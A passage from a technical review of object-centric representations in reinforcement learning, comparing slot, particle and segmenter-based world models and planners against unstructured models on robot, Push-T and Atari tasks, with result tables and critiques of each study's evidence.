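ObjectZero learned faster than DreamerV3 and the other slot agents on the robot reaching task, and its advantage over them at lifting a block ranged from slight to clear. But it only matched EfficientZeroV2 on both tasks. Replacing the whole-image code with slots therefore gave no measurable benefit here, and ObjectZero's wins over the other agents may be due more to the tree search it shares with EfficientZeroV2. The large gains in the other experiments came on tasks that require the agent to compare objects, which neither of these tasks does.

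**COMET** covers more tasks. It finds that a world model predicts poorly when it must produce all the next slots from a single action vector, because everything about every object must then pass through that vector. COMET instead joins the action to each slot separately, so "push left" can move the block in front of the arm without affecting the block behind it. Tree search tries out sequences of actions inside the model and spends more trials on those that look promising. The policy is then trained to match the share of trials that began with each action. If 30 of 50 trials began with "left", 15 with "up" and 5 with "right", the policy would learn to choose them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time.

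The researchers tested COMET on the five tasks from the 2023 benchmark, two more robot tasks and a first-person shooting game. Early in training, it had the highest average score of all the agents that could attempt every task. These included UniZero, the tree-search agent without slots on which COMET builds. The average again hides a split:

- On the two comparison tasks, COMET learned faster than the others and ended with higher success.
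- On object interaction and in the shooting game, it was about level with the others. In the shooting game nearly every object matters, so relevance scores have little to remove.
- On lifting a block and pushing a cube, its results were moderate, and OCDreamer, a version of Dreamer with slots, did better.

Vakhitov and colleagues attribute the moderate results to the encoder, which sometimes merged the cube and the background into one slot. That cannot be the whole explanation, because OCDreamer used the same frozen encoders on these tasks. COMET's relevance scores may make the problem worse, though the experiment did not test this. An agent that learns to ignore the background will also ignore a cube in the same slot, while an agent that attends to every slot can still find some trace of the cube.

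### Where policies on slots break down

Other slot agents also struggle with lifting and pushing. Mosbach and colleagues found that one cause is the training data. An encoder usually trains on random play, and a robot arm that moves at random almost never lifts a block. A frozen encoder therefore reconstructs lifted blocks poorly, just as the agent begins to succeed. Unlike ObjectZero and COMET, which freeze their encoders, SOLD continues to train its encoder on what the agent encounters, and its reconstructions of lifted blocks became accurate.

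Training the encoder further also causes a problem, because the codes change meaning while the policy is learning to use them. Ferraro, Nakano and colleagues (2025), in *When Object-Centric World Models Meet Policy Learning*, studied an agent that kept training its world model and still failed. Their model, DLPWM, describes a scene by particles instead of slots. Each particle has its own numbers for position, depth, size, transparency and appearance, so the code separates properties as well as objects. They expected this separation to make a policy more robust.

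DLPWM reconstructed scenes more faithfully than DreamerV3 by a measure of visual similarity, including scenes with new combinations of shape and colour, and it predicted about as well over 15 steps. But DreamerV3 earned more reward when the agent had to lift a cube. The DLPWM agents learned to reach the cube within about 100,000 steps and then struggled to grasp and lift it. This happened with both networks that Ferraro and colleagues tried for combining the particles.

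To find out why, they looked at the object's code before and after 39 contacts with the arm, taken from ten episodes. The values for position, size and appearance began to shift in the ten frames before contact, when the arm was close but the object had not moved. They should have stayed the same until the arm moved the object, but the code was also picking up information about the nearby arm.

An agent can tolerate an error in an object's estimated position while it is crossing the table. To grasp the object, it needs the exact position relative to the gripper, but the estimate becomes unreliable at that point. If the encoded position of a motionless cube drifts by half the width of the gripper, the policy will steer towards the wrong place. The policy also trains on imagined sequences, so it may learn to respond to drift that occurs only in those sequences. Ferraro and colleagues mention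 occasional switches in which particle describes which object as another possible cause.

This diagnosis is plausible, but the only evidence is that the faulty codes and the failed grasps occurred at the same time. The researchers did not correct the codes and check whether grasping improved, and they trained each agent only twice. Other slot agents can learn to grasp. SOLD scored 86% on picking up a red block, so the failure comes from particular encoders rather than from object codes in general.

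As a next step, Ferraro and colleagues propose giving the policy a running average of each object's code to smooth out short disturbances. Suppose the average keeps 80% of its old value and takes 20% from each new frame. If a cube is at rest at position 0.50 and the arm's approach changes the encoded position to 0.60 for one frame, the average moves only to 0.52. But the average also lags behind real movement. If the cube moves to 0.60 and stays there, the average is only about halfway there after three frames, which is too slow for a grasp. They would therefore also give the policy the raw code, and the policy would have to learn when to rely on each.

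## Do objects help an agent reach new goals?

A goal-conditioned agent receives its goal as an input, so one trained policy can pursue different goals. The designer can specify the goal as a picture of the desired scene, an encoder's code for that picture, or a target position for one object. All three describe a final arrangement, so they cannot express a goal that depends on what the agent did along the way, such as touching every ice floe in Frostbite exactly once.

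A test on new goals may ask for a new arrangement of familiar objects. It may also include more objects than in training, or objects that look different or respond differently to a push. An agent that copes with one of these changes may fail at another, and most experiments test only new arrangements.

### When distance to the goal misleads

The agent needs a measure of how far it is from the goal. A common choice is the distance between the code of the current scene, $z$, and the code of the goal, $z_g$, which gives the reward $r=-\lVert z-z_g\rVert$.

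Suppose a robot arm covers 400 pixels and a cube covers 16. The goal picture shows the cube in a new place and the arm at rest, but only the cube matters. The table compares an outcome where the arm ends up 0.3 screen widths from its position in the goal picture with one where the cube is still 0.4 screen widths from its target. The pixel distance is the number of wrong pixels, and the separate codes hold only positions.

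| Outcome | Pixel distance | Separate codes, squared distances added | Cube's code only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube in place, arm elsewhere | 800 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Arm in place, cube not moved | 32 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

By pixel distance, the agent does far better to leave the cube alone and move the arm to its goal position. Giving each object its own code removes the effect of size, but adding up the distances between codes is not always enough. If the agent placed the cube correctly but left the arm 0.5 screen widths from its goal position, that outcome would score 0.25 and again look worse than leaving the cube alone. The agent avoids this only if it can leave the arm out of the comparison.

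A mixed code makes that difficult. With the earlier two-block code, $(r+b,\;r-b)=(10,-4)$, an agent whose goal involves only the blue block still needs both numbers. The first number alone doesn't determine the blue block's position, because the sum is 10 whether red is at 3 and blue at 7 or both are at 5.

### Goals that agents set for themselves

*Curiosity Driven Exploration of Learned Disentangled Goal Spaces* (Laversanne-Finot, Péré and Oudeyer, 2018) tested whether the form of a learned representation matters when an agent sets its own goals. A simulated arm with seven joints could grasp one of two balls. The other was a distractor that moved at random and that the arm could not move. An encoder first learned a representation from images of the scene. The agent then repeatedly picked target values for part of that representation and tried to reach them.

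In the modular version, each goal concerned one small group of entries, called a module. The agent tracked its recent improvement $\Upsilon_i$ at reaching goals in each of the $N$ modules, and chose module $i$ with probability

$$p(i)=0.9\,\frac{\Upsilon_i}{\sum_k \Upsilon_k}+\frac{0.1}{N}.$$

The agent divides its learned code into modules and usually practices the ones where it is improving most. If one of five modules accounts for 80% of the total improvement, the agent chooses it 74% of the time. With a disentangled code from a β-VAE, the agent soon concentrated on the modules for the ball it could grasp, because it made no progress at controlling the distractor. It moved the ball to as many different places as an agent with hand-made position features did. With an entangled code, the agent explored less well using modules than when it treated the whole code as one goal, because each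 module held only part of the ball's position.

The experiment used the same two encoders, one disentangled and one entangled, for all its runs. Locatello and colleagues found that disentanglement varies greatly with the random seed, so some of the gap may be due to those particular encoders. The experiment also scored the agent on reaching a variety of places, which is easier than reaching a goal that someone else has chosen.

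*COBRA* (Watters, Matthey and colleagues, 2019) uses MONet's slots instead of separate factors. Its agent moves coloured shapes on a flat screen by clicking on a shape and then clicking again to choose a direction. Each shape covers about 1.7% of the screen, so with four shapes only about 7% of random clicks would hit one. COBRA therefore trains two networks against each other. One predicts what an action will do to each slot, and the other chooses actions whose effects the first predicts badly. Clicks on empty space change nothing and are easy to predict, so the second network learns to click on objects.

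COBRA then freezes everything it has learned and trains only a small network that predicts reward for the current task. To act, it simulates a batch of actions one step ahead and picks the one with the highest predicted reward. It needed about 15 episodes to master the easiest task, bringing certain objects to a hidden location, and about 600 for sorting by colour. Watters and colleagues also report strong results on held-out tests with more objects, new colours and new colour pairs. But COBRA must learn a new reward predictor for every task, so it still needs a little practice on each new goal. Its model also treats each slot separately, which works only because the shapes never collide.

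SMORL, the agent from *Self-supervised Visual Reinforcement Learning with Object-centric Representations*, needs no external reward. Its SCALOR codes represent appearance and position separately, so it can pick a visible object, sample a new position for it, and try to move it there. When it later receives a goal image, it splits the image into objects and works through them one at a time. For each goal, it compares one object with that object's target, as in the last column of the table above. Earlier agents that measured distance in a single vector had to move all the objects into place at once.

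Handling objects one at a time assumes that they do not interfere with each other. An agent that places a red cube and then pushes a green one past it may knock the red cube out of position.

### More objects than in training

In *Entity-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Object Manipulation from Pixels*, Haramati, Daniel and Tamar (2024) built an agent that processes all objects together. It encodes images of the scene and the goal, taken from several cameras, as sets of particles, the kind of representation that Ferraro and colleagues later used in DLPWM. A transformer, EIT, relates the particles in the scene to one another and to those in the goal, without being given the matches.

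With one cube, every method tested learned to push it to its target. With two or more, the agent that received images as a single vector learned nothing. On three cubes, the Entity Interaction Transformer (EIT) working from images outperformed an unstructured network that received the cubes' true positions.

The agents trained on three cubes then faced goals in which all the cubes had to end up side by side. EIT succeeded 96% of the time from true positions and 71% from images, while SMORL succeeded 72% of the time from true positions. EIT's lead was larger when two cubes had to enter a narrow corridor in the right order, and it did significantly better on that task from images than SMORL did from true positions.

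Haramati and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect that such an agent can handle extra objects. Suppose the true value of an action is an average over objects, each weighing the others by attention, and the network has the same form. If its values are off by less than $\varepsilon$ on up to $M$ objects and its attention weights by less than $\delta$, then with $k$ more objects

$$\lvert \hat Q-Q^*\rvert\le 3\varepsilon+\frac{3(M+k)+2}{1-\gamma}\,\delta,$$

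where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The possible error grows only linearly with the number of objects. The theorem applies to tasks that call for much the same procedure on each object, and only for $k$ up to $M-1$. An agent trained on three cubes therefore has a guarantee for at most five.

An agent trained on three cubes could still push six to their targets, and its return fell roughly linearly as cubes were added. Another agent, trained with one red, one green and one blue cube, sorted twelve cubes around goal positions of matching colour. This is strong evidence for generalisation to new numbers of objects, although the encoder had already trained on scenes with six cubes, so the six-cube test measured only the policy's generalisation. The agents also trained on a reward computed from the cubes' true positions, and did worse when the reward was computed from images.

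### Planning towards a picture

Most current work replaces the goal-conditioned policy with a planner, which can use a new goal without further training. A world model predicts the code $\hat S_{t+H}$ that a sequence of $H$ actions would produce, and the planner searches for the sequence that minimises $\lVert \hat S_{t+H}-S_g\rVert^2$. The agent carries out the first part of the plan, observes the scene again and replans. If the order of the slots can change, the planner must first match the predicted slots to the goal slots. Otherwise, the distance could be large even when the predicted scene matches the goal, because two slots are swapped.

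*Causal-JEPA* (Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Push-T, in which a small disc has to push a T-shaped block into a given pose. The paper compared slot-based world models with DINO-WM, a world model that predicts the features a frozen DINOv2 network computes for every image patch. The paper's own model, C-JEPA, is trained to infer some slots' hidden recent history from the other slots, which is meant to teach it how objects affect one another.

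| World model | Numbers per frame | Success |
|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, patch features | 75,264 | 91.3% |
| The same predictor with slots | 768 | 60.7% |
| Slots with a different predictor | 768 | 76.0% |
| C-JEPA, which also hides slots in training | 768 | 88.7% |

Replacing patches with slots, without other changes, lowered the success rate by 31 percentage points. C-JEPA recovered almost all of this loss but did not outperform the patch-based model, DINO-WM. It did plan faster, taking 673 seconds for 50 episodes, compared with 5,763 seconds for DINO-WM.

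*Slot-MPC* (Spieler, Villar-Corrales and Behnke, 2026) used slots from SAVi on four robot tasks: pressing a button, pulling a lever, stacking two blocks and placing a square nut on a peg. Most planners sample hundreds of action sequences and keep the best. Slot-MPC starts from one sequence, suggested by a policy that imitates expert demonstrations, and improves it by gradient descent through the world model. The table shows success rates in percent over 50 episodes.

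| Version | Button | Lever | Stack | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot-MPC | 64 | 52 | 42 | 22 |
| One vector instead of slots | 62 | 48 | 20 | 4 |
| Imitation policy without planning | 64 | 52 | 36 | 18 |
| Planning without the imitation policy | 32 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Sampling instead of gradient descent | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Distance between masks instead of slots | 58 | 50 | 30 | 10 |

Slots made little difference on the button and the lever, but they doubled success at stacking and raised the number of successful episodes on the square nut from 2 to 11. The last row directly tests the problem with size. Spieler and colleagues attribute the drop to the background and large objects, which dominate mask comparisons. Comparing masks by IoU reduces this bias.

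Planning contributed much less than the slots did. It added three successes out of 50 at stacking, two on the square nut and none on the other tasks. Most of the agent's skill came from imitating demonstrations of the same task, so these results provide little evidence about whether it can reach new kinds of goals.

DINO-WM failed in every episode on all four tasks, but this is weak evidence against patch features because DINO-WM plans by sampling, and Slot-MPC almost never succeeded when it planned that way.

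### How good do the slots need to be?

C-JEPA planned well even though its encoder, VideoSAUR, split the Push-T objects into pieces and mixed them with the background. In August 2026, Nazirjonov and colleagues asked whether slot quality matters for planning. They saved a SlotContrast encoder at several stages of training, trained the same kind of world model on each version, and used the same planner throughout.

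On Push-T, planning success correlated strongly with slot quality (0.96 with FG-ARI and 0.94 with mBO), though the gains levelled off once the slots were good. With the best slots, the agent succeeded 84.7% of the time.

Performance depends less on separating objects than the correlation suggests. An encoder that trains longer may also describe each object more accurately, which would help the planner too. VideoSAUR's fragmented slots still gave 74.7% in the same minimal setup, so clean separation added about ten percentage points.

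A second experiment tested hiding slots during training and giving the model the agent's position, both of which C-JEPA relies on. The table shows the success rate on Push-T in percent.

| Encoder | Agent's position given | No slots hidden | One hidden | Two hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlotContrast | Yes | 85.3 | 82.7 | 82.7 |
| SlotContrast | No | 84.7 | 72.0 | 34.0 |
| VideoSAUR | Yes | 73.3 | 85.3 | 83.3 |
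| VideoSAUR | No | 74.7 | 52.0 | 49.3 |

Hiding slots helped only when the slots were poor and the model also knew the agent's position. This casts doubt on the explanation that hiding objects teaches a model how they interact. If it did, hiding slots should also help a model that learns from slots alone. Nazirjonov and colleagues suspect that the model instead uses the agent's position as a shortcut.

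The other task in the study, OGBench-Cube, is closer to the example of the arm and the cube. A robot has to move a cube to within 4 cm of its target, and the arm's final position does not count. Planning success levelled off early, and slot scores predicted it poorly because the large arm dominates those scores. The task also separates methods poorly because random actions already succeed 48% of the time.

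In Push-T, by contrast, an episode succeeds only if both the disc and the block are in place. Almost everything large in the picture is relevant, so the task is a poor test of slots' main theoretical advantage over patches. This may be one reason DINO-WM does so well on it.

### New colours and new combinations

Nazirjonov and colleagues then tested their slot model, DINO-WM and LeWM without retraining, changing one aspect of the environment at a time. LeWM is a world model trained from scratch that represents the whole scene as a single vector. When objects on Push-T changed colour, the slot model kept the highest success rate, DINO-WM's fell moderately, and LeWM's collapsed. A new background colour lowered all three success rates, LeWM's the most. On OGBench-Cube, the slot model and DINO-WM stayed close to their normal success rates under every change, including new lighting and camera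 angles.

Unlike the slot model, LeWM uses a single vector and has no pretrained features. DINO-WM has pretrained features but does not divide them into objects, and it was about as robust as the slot model, so pretraining probably explains most of LeWM's disadvantage. The slot model's small lead over DINO-WM on Push-T is also hard to interpret, because the slot model used features from DINOv3, while DINO-WM used the older DINOv2.

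Feng, Lippe and Magliacane (2025), in *Learning Interactive World Model for Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, tested new combinations of skills as well as new appearances. Their model, FIOC-WM, divides each object's code into a constant part $c$, such as colour, and a changing part $d$, such as position. It predicts the changing part of object $i$ from the object itself, the action $a$ and only those objects $j$ that currently affect it. Leaving out random noise, the prediction is

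$$d^i_{t+1}=f_{\text{self}}(d^i_t,c^i,a_t)+\sum_{j\in\mathcal N_t(i)}f_{\text{inter}}(d^i_t,d^j_t,c^j).$$

A goal for this agent is a set of interactions. To move a kettle to the stove, a high-level policy first specifies contact between the arm and the kettle, then between the kettle and the stove, and a low-level policy carries out each step. The table shows success rates on tests that differ from training.

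| What is new | Task | FIOC-WM | EIT | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object attributes | Push and switch | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Object attributes | Household robot (iGibson) | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Object attributes | Tabletop robot (Libero) | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Combination of attributes | Tabletop robot (Libero) | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Combination of skills | Push and switch | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
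| Combination of skills | Kitchen robot | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.59 |

The two agents with object codes scored higher than DreamerV3 in every row, but the margin in the first row was negligible. TD-MPC2, which also has no object codes, scored highest in that row, with 0.95. Some of the other gaps are small compared with the variation between runs.

The clearest gains are on new combinations of skills, the closest these experiments come to testing a new kind of goal. Object codes alone do not explain these gains. When Feng and colleagues removed the high-level policy, success on new attribute combinations in Libero fell from 0.70 to 0.42. Removing the model of interactions lowered it to 0.52, and merging the constant and changing parts of each object's code lowered it to 0.64. The agent's ability to break a task into steps therefore mattered more than how finely it divided its codes.

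### New shapes and new physics

None of the three models in the August 2026 study performed well when the block or the disc on Push-T changed shape. Nazirjonov and colleagues attribute this to contact: a push that used to turn the block has a different effect on a new shape. This is plausible, but a new shape also changes the encoder's input, and the test does not separate the two causes. Testing a heavier block that looked the same would separate them. FIOC-WM has a similar limit, since its model of interactions works mainly for the categories of object it was trained on.

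*Do-JEPA* (Resani and Shi, 2026) addresses physics more directly. Resani and Shi point out that hiding an object, as C-JEPA does, changes the model's input but not the physical events. Their method saves a simulator's state and runs the simulator twice from there, once with an action and once with a reference action, usually doing nothing. The model learns to predict the difference between the two outcomes. If a sliding cube moves 5 cm with a push and 1 cm without one, the push caused 4 cm of the movement.

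On three robot benchmarks with altered physics, such as changed masses, this training reduced the error in predicted effects by about 20% compared with a model trained on the same pairs of runs without taking their difference. The method requires returning to exactly the same state, which is possible in a simulator but not with a real robot. The 20% improvement is also in prediction, and a planner may still miss its goal even if the model predicts the effects of a push somewhat more accurately.

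## Must object structure be built in, or do ordinary networks learn it?

Even if an agent must represent objects separately, it may not need slots. An ordinary network might learn to separate objects while learning to predict what happens next, or a segmenter trained on labelled masks might separate them for the agent. A very large model might also play well without any component dedicated to objects.

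### The same world model with and without slots

In 2019, Kipf, van der Pol and Welling introduced the Contrastive Structured World Model (C-SWM), which splits a frame into slots and uses a graph network to predict how the slots change, without reconstructing the frame. The 2026 survey *World Models* still lists generalisation to new arrangements of objects as an advantage of such models.

Saanum, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2024), in *Next State Prediction Gives Rise to Entangled, Yet Compositional Representations of Objects*, tested whether that advantage depends on the slots. Their comparison model, CWM, has the same kind of training loss but encodes the whole frame as one vector $z_t$. An ordinary network $d$ then predicts the next vector from this one and the action $a_t$:

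$$L=\lVert z_{t+1}-d(z_t,a_t)\rVert^2+\max\big(0,\;\lambda-\lVert z^--d(z_t,a_t)\rVert^2\big).$$

The first term pulls the prediction towards the code of the real next frame. An encoder could make this term zero by giving every frame the same code, so the second term pushes the prediction away from the code $z^-$ of another frame until their squared distance reaches $\lambda$.

Both models trained on five sets of videos: cubes on a grid, three bodies moving under physical forces, four flat shapes that move, turn and change size, and two sets of simulated 3D objects. The first two sets come from the C-SWM paper, which used them to show the benefits of slots. In the test, each model predicted ten steps ahead (three for the 3D objects) without new frames. A prediction counted as correct if, among the final frames of 1,000 test videos, the right frame's code was the closest to the predicted code.

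CWM matched or beat C-SWM on all five sets, so slots were not necessary for good prediction with familiar kinds of objects in new arrangements. But the measure is fairly lenient. If five cubes can each be in one of 25 places, knowing where three of them are is usually enough to pick out the right frame from 1,000. Each model is also scored using its own codes, so its score drops little if its encoder leaves out an object.

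### Objects inside a mixed code

To test whether CWM had separated the objects by itself, Saanum and colleagues made pairs of frames in which a single object changed. They trained a linear classifier to identify which object had changed from the absolute difference between the two frames' codes. With the most training data, its accuracy was nearly 100% for the cubes and the three bodies, and about 70% on the harder datasets. With codes from untrained networks, accuracy was only slightly better than chance.

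A code can contain the objects' positions and still do poorly on this probe. The two sliding blocks, red at $r$ and blue at $b$, illustrate this.

| Code | Absolute change when red moves one step | Absolute change when blue moves one step |
|---|---|---|
| $(r+b,\;r-b)$ | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| $(r+0.3b,\;0.3r+b)$ | (1, 0.3) | (0.3, 1) |
| $(r,\;b)$ | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |

The first code determines both positions exactly, but the probe could only guess, because the two moves produce the same absolute change. In the second code, every number depends on both blocks, but the probe would be perfect, because red mostly changes the first number and blue mostly changes the second. CWM's codes overlapped in this way. A code that scores 70% may therefore still contain all the information, and a code can score 100% without being disentangled.

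The overlap may even be useful. In CWM, pushing the red cube and pushing the blue cube in the same direction changed the code in similar ways, more so than in C-SWM. Saanum and colleagues suggest that this helps a model apply what it learned about one object to another, but they did not test this. C-SWM can reuse what it learns in a different way, because it processes every slot with the same small networks.

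Prediction made a large difference. A contrastive model that learned only to match a still frame with an altered copy of itself scored near chance on the probe. Autoencoders also tended to separate objects better when they had to predict the next frame, although the plain autoencoder copied new 3D scenes more accurately. Prediction probably helps because a network can recognise an altered frame from almost any mixture of features, whereas it can predict the effect of a push more easily if the push changes the code in the same way wherever the other objects are. Some large vision transformers learn a degree of binding from still images, so prediction isn't always necessary.

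Defenders of slots can reply that CWM's objects became easier to separate as the training set grew, and that it needed a lot of data, whereas C-SWM has separate codes from the start. The classifier also had labels for which object had changed, and no agent had to use the codes to earn a reward. Saanum and colleagues say they don't know whether the result extends to natural videos, where they would want to compare larger slot models such as VideoSAUR.

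### New combinations with limited data

In *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, Kapl, Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) studied how much the amount of data matters. They built three synthetic worlds and trained networks to answer questions about pictures of them. One world, CLEVRTex, has 192 kinds of object, each a different combination of shape, size and material. They reserved a fifth of the kinds for testing. The easy training set contained all the rest, about 154 kinds, and the hard one only about 38. Every test object was a new combination of properties the networks had seen in training.

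The answering network received either DINOv2's patch features (98,304 numbers per image) or seven slots from DINOSAURv2, which compresses those features into 1,792 numbers. The table shows the slots' lead on new combinations, in percentage points.

| World | Small network, easy | Small network, hard | Larger network, easy | Larger network, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVRTex | +7.0 | +5.6 | −2.9 | +0.1 |
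| Super-CLEVR | −0.3 | +1.2 | −3.5 | +0.4 |
| MOVi-C | +1.0 | +1.6 | −0.8 | 0.0 |

Kapl and colleagues conclude that object codes are better for harder generalisation. This holds for the small answering network, where the largest gain from object codes was 12.3 points, on a CLEVRTex set of medium difficulty. With the larger network, object codes have almost no advantage on the hardest sets, and patch features do better on the easy ones.

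The slots' compactness alone does not explain the gains. When a learned attention layer compressed the patch features into seven vectors, the small network did worse than with seven slots on every training set. However, the slot model had the advantage of also training on images from each world, while DINOv2 was not trained further.

Slots also needed less data and computation than patches. On the easy version of Super-CLEVR, the answering network needed 1.5 times as much computation to match its slot accuracy when using patches. With three times as much, patches ended 3.5 points ahead. These figures exclude the computation used to train the slot model. On the easy version of MOVi-C, patches overtook slots only with the larger network and all 40,000 training images. Variety mattered more than quantity, as nearly all models did at least as well with about 16,000 images from the most varied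 set as with 40,000 from the next most varied.

Kapl and colleagues also gave the answering network the true properties of every visible object. It was almost perfect on new combinations after training on the easy version of CLEVRTex, but struggled to reach 80% after training on the hard one. Even a perfect list of objects does not guarantee that the network can handle new combinations, because it can tie its answers to the combinations in its training data. Agents in the 2023 benchmark similarly tied their rule to familiar colours.

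An agent learning from reward often has a small policy network and little varied experience, the conditions under which slots did better. This supports the claim that object representations help an agent learn, but not the stronger claim that it needs them to recombine what it has learned, because patch features generalised about as well with a larger answering network.

### Segmenters that learned from masks

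Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, accept that representing objects separately is useful but doubt that models need to discover them without labels. They compared slot models with two segmenters, HQES and Segment Anything (SAM), which outline objects without naming them. Neither segmenter had trained on the synthetic test scenes. Each cell gives FG-ARI, then mBO, in percent.

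| Model | MOVi-C | MOVi-E |
|---|---|---|
| SlotDiffusion | 66.9 / 43.6 | 67.6 / 26.4 |
| DINOSAUR | 67.0 / 34.5 | 71.1 / 24.2 |
| FT-DINOSAUR | 73.3 / 44.2 | 71.1 / 29.9 |
| HQES | 79.3 / 65.4 | 87.2 / 63.8 |
| SAM | 79.7 / 73.5 | 84.7 / 69.7 |

The segmenters' masks fit far better, particularly in the crowded scenes of MOVi-E. The segmenters also handle any number of objects without a fixed set of slots. But their training included images with the correct masks (about 151,000 for HQES and 11 million for SAM), which slot models do not need. Rubinstein and colleagues call HQES sample-efficient, which is true compared with SAM, but people still had to outline a very large number of objects. Users of the finished segmenter do not have to repeat that work.

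Rubinstein and colleagues then tested whether good masks help a classifier that relies too much on backgrounds and may, for example, fail to recognise a water bird photographed on land. Their method, OCCAM, cuts out each object, places it on grey, and passes the crop to CLIP, the image-and-caption network. It must then choose the crop that shows the main object. One version chooses the crop that several classifiers label with the highest confidence. Another chooses the crop that gives the *correct* label the highest probability, so it needs the correct label in advance. The table gives accuracy in percent, measured on the worst-performing group of images for Waterbirds and UrbanCars.

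| Test | Whole image | Slot masks, chosen by certainty | HQES masks, chosen by certainty | HQES masks, chosen with the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 83.6 | 83.8 | 86.8 | 96.0 |
| ImageNet-9 | 91.9 | 84.0 | 88.6 | 95.2 |
| ImageNet-D | 17.6 | 52.4 | 60.4 | 68.0 |
| UrbanCars | 87.2 | 95.2 | 95.2 | 100.0 |

The last column shows how much the masks could help if something else always picked the right object. Rubinstein and colleagues point out that this accuracy is not achievable in practice. If CLIP classifies a patch of gravel as a duck, this version will choose the gravel whenever the correct answer is "duck". When OCCAM chose by certainty instead, masks still improved accuracy a great deal on ImageNet-D but lowered it on ImageNet-9.

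Even a perfect segmentation of Pong doesn't show an agent that the ball matters and the score display does not. The agent has to learn this from reward, or someone has to specify it. Since the segmenter still divides the scene into objects, its success is an argument against unsupervised discovery but doesn't affect the case for object structure.

### A few labelled frames per game

Game screens look little like the photographs that segmenters learn from, so a user may have to show a segmenter which objects to find. In OC-STORM (Zhang, Jelley and colleagues, 2025, *Object-Centric World Models from Few-Shot Annotations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*), a person marks the important objects, two to four in each Atari game, in only about 6 to 12 frames. Cutie, a segmenter pretrained on natural video and then frozen, finds the same objects in later frames and outputs a vector of 2,048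 numbers for each object.

OC-STORM adds these vectors to STORM, a world model that otherwise learns from a downscaled image of the whole screen. At each time step, attention layers relate the objects to one another and to the image, while other layers track each object over time. As with DreamerV3, the policy trains on sequences generated by the world model.

The comparison used 26 Atari games, with 100,000 steps of experience in each. Scores are human-normalised percentages. The detectable games are the 13 in which the segmenters could consistently find every object that matters.

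| Agent | Mean | Median | 13 detectable games, mean | 13 other games, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 106.6 | 33.2 | 144.0 | 69.2 |
| DreamerV3 with Cutie's objects | 119.4 | 42.6 | 160.8 | 78.0 |
| STORM | 114.2 | 42.5 | 147.7 | 80.8 |
| STORM with Cutie's objects (OC-STORM) | 134.8 | 43.8 | 186.2 | 83.4 |
| STORM with objects from SAM2 | 124.6 | 35.0 | 175.9 | 73.3 |
| STORM with Cutie's masks only | 107.2 | 35.5 | 142.4 | 72.0 |

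OC-STORM scored higher than STORM in 18 games, lower in seven and the same in one. The mean overstates the typical benefit, because Krull alone accounts for more than half of the rise in the mean, and the median hardly changed. Representing objects by masks alone did not help, and SAM2's vectors helped less than Cutie's even though SAM2 is the better segmenter. The OC-STORM paper suggests that SAM2's vectors lose information about position.

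Ordinary world models can reproduce the objects in Atari games relatively easily because the graphics are simple. Hollow Knight is harder because its scenery is detailed. STORM reproduced the game's backgrounds well but failed to reproduce the player and the boss, the enemy the player must defeat. With about three hours of play per boss, OC-STORM learned faster and played better than STORM in most fights, with the clearest gains against difficult bosses.

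By choosing two or three objects out of everything on the screen, the person who marks the frames also tells the agent what is relevant, which a slot model has to leave to the policy. The segmenter has trouble with several identical objects, such as the ice floes in Frostbite, where OC-STORM scored 260 and STORM 366. Its vectors also don't describe walls and open spaces well, so the agent still needs the whole image. The Atari tests used the same games for training and testing, so they show faster learning but don't measure how well the agent handles new combinations.

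### High scores without slots

World models without object codes can exceed OC-STORM's mean score of 134.8%. *DyMoDreamer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, September 2025) reported a mean of 156.6% on the same 26 games with the same amount of experience. Its agent extends DreamerV3 and uses no slots, segmenter or labelled frames. The two papers did not run a controlled comparison.

DyMoDreamer has no separate codes for objects, but its designers built in the assumption that moving things deserve attention. It marks every pixel that has changed since the previous frame, widens the marked areas a little, blanks out the rest, and passes the result to a second encoder. In Pong, little more than the ball and the moving paddles would remain, so the ball can no longer disappear in the average over a mostly empty screen. The agent also receives the full frame, because stationary objects can matter too,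 such as the carrots the player must protect in Gopher.

*Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026) deliberately uses standard components with no structure specific to games. One model learned several Atari games from recorded play, and policies trained entirely inside it eventually matched the level of play in the recordings. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) trained a single model on all 26 games and scored 110.4%, compared with 114.2% for 26 separate STORM models that took up twice the storage.

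These results show that unstructured models can learn many games from limited experience. Because every test game was also a training game, they don't test whether the models recombine what they learn. An agent can also average above 100% without playing most games as well as a person. DreamerV3's mean is 106.6%, but its median is 33.2%, and in Seaquest it scored 566 against a person's 42,055. Small changes can also undo a good score, as Derstroff and colleagues found when they shifted the picture.

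### General models in familiar and unfamiliar games

General multimodal models, which take in text and images, start a game with no reward-based training on it. *AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, November 2026) tested several of them, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, on 20 Atari games. The models received the rules and a short history of play, and the game paused while they chose up to ten actions at a time. Each run lasted 30 seconds of game time.

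Small PPO agents, each trained on a single game, ranked first in 14 of the 16 games for which they were available. The general models often misjudged which way an object was moving. With long histories, they also tended to repeat old action sequences regardless of what the new frames showed. These are failures to follow objects through time, which supports the case for explicit object codes, although PPO agents play well without them. The tested models are also older than the GPT-6 models that OpenAI began releasing in September 2026.

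Results in unfamiliar games depend heavily on the game and the system. *NitroGen* (2026) trained a model to imitate players in 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games. In games it had not trained on, the model's success rate was up to 52% higher in relative terms than that of a model trained from scratch (for example, 38% instead of 25%). *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, describes a much weaker result on PlaySuite, a benchmark of 5,734 games from small developers. In the larger of the benchmark's two collections, the best of fourteen open models averaged 0.84 on a progress scale from 0 to 4 when given no history of earlier play.

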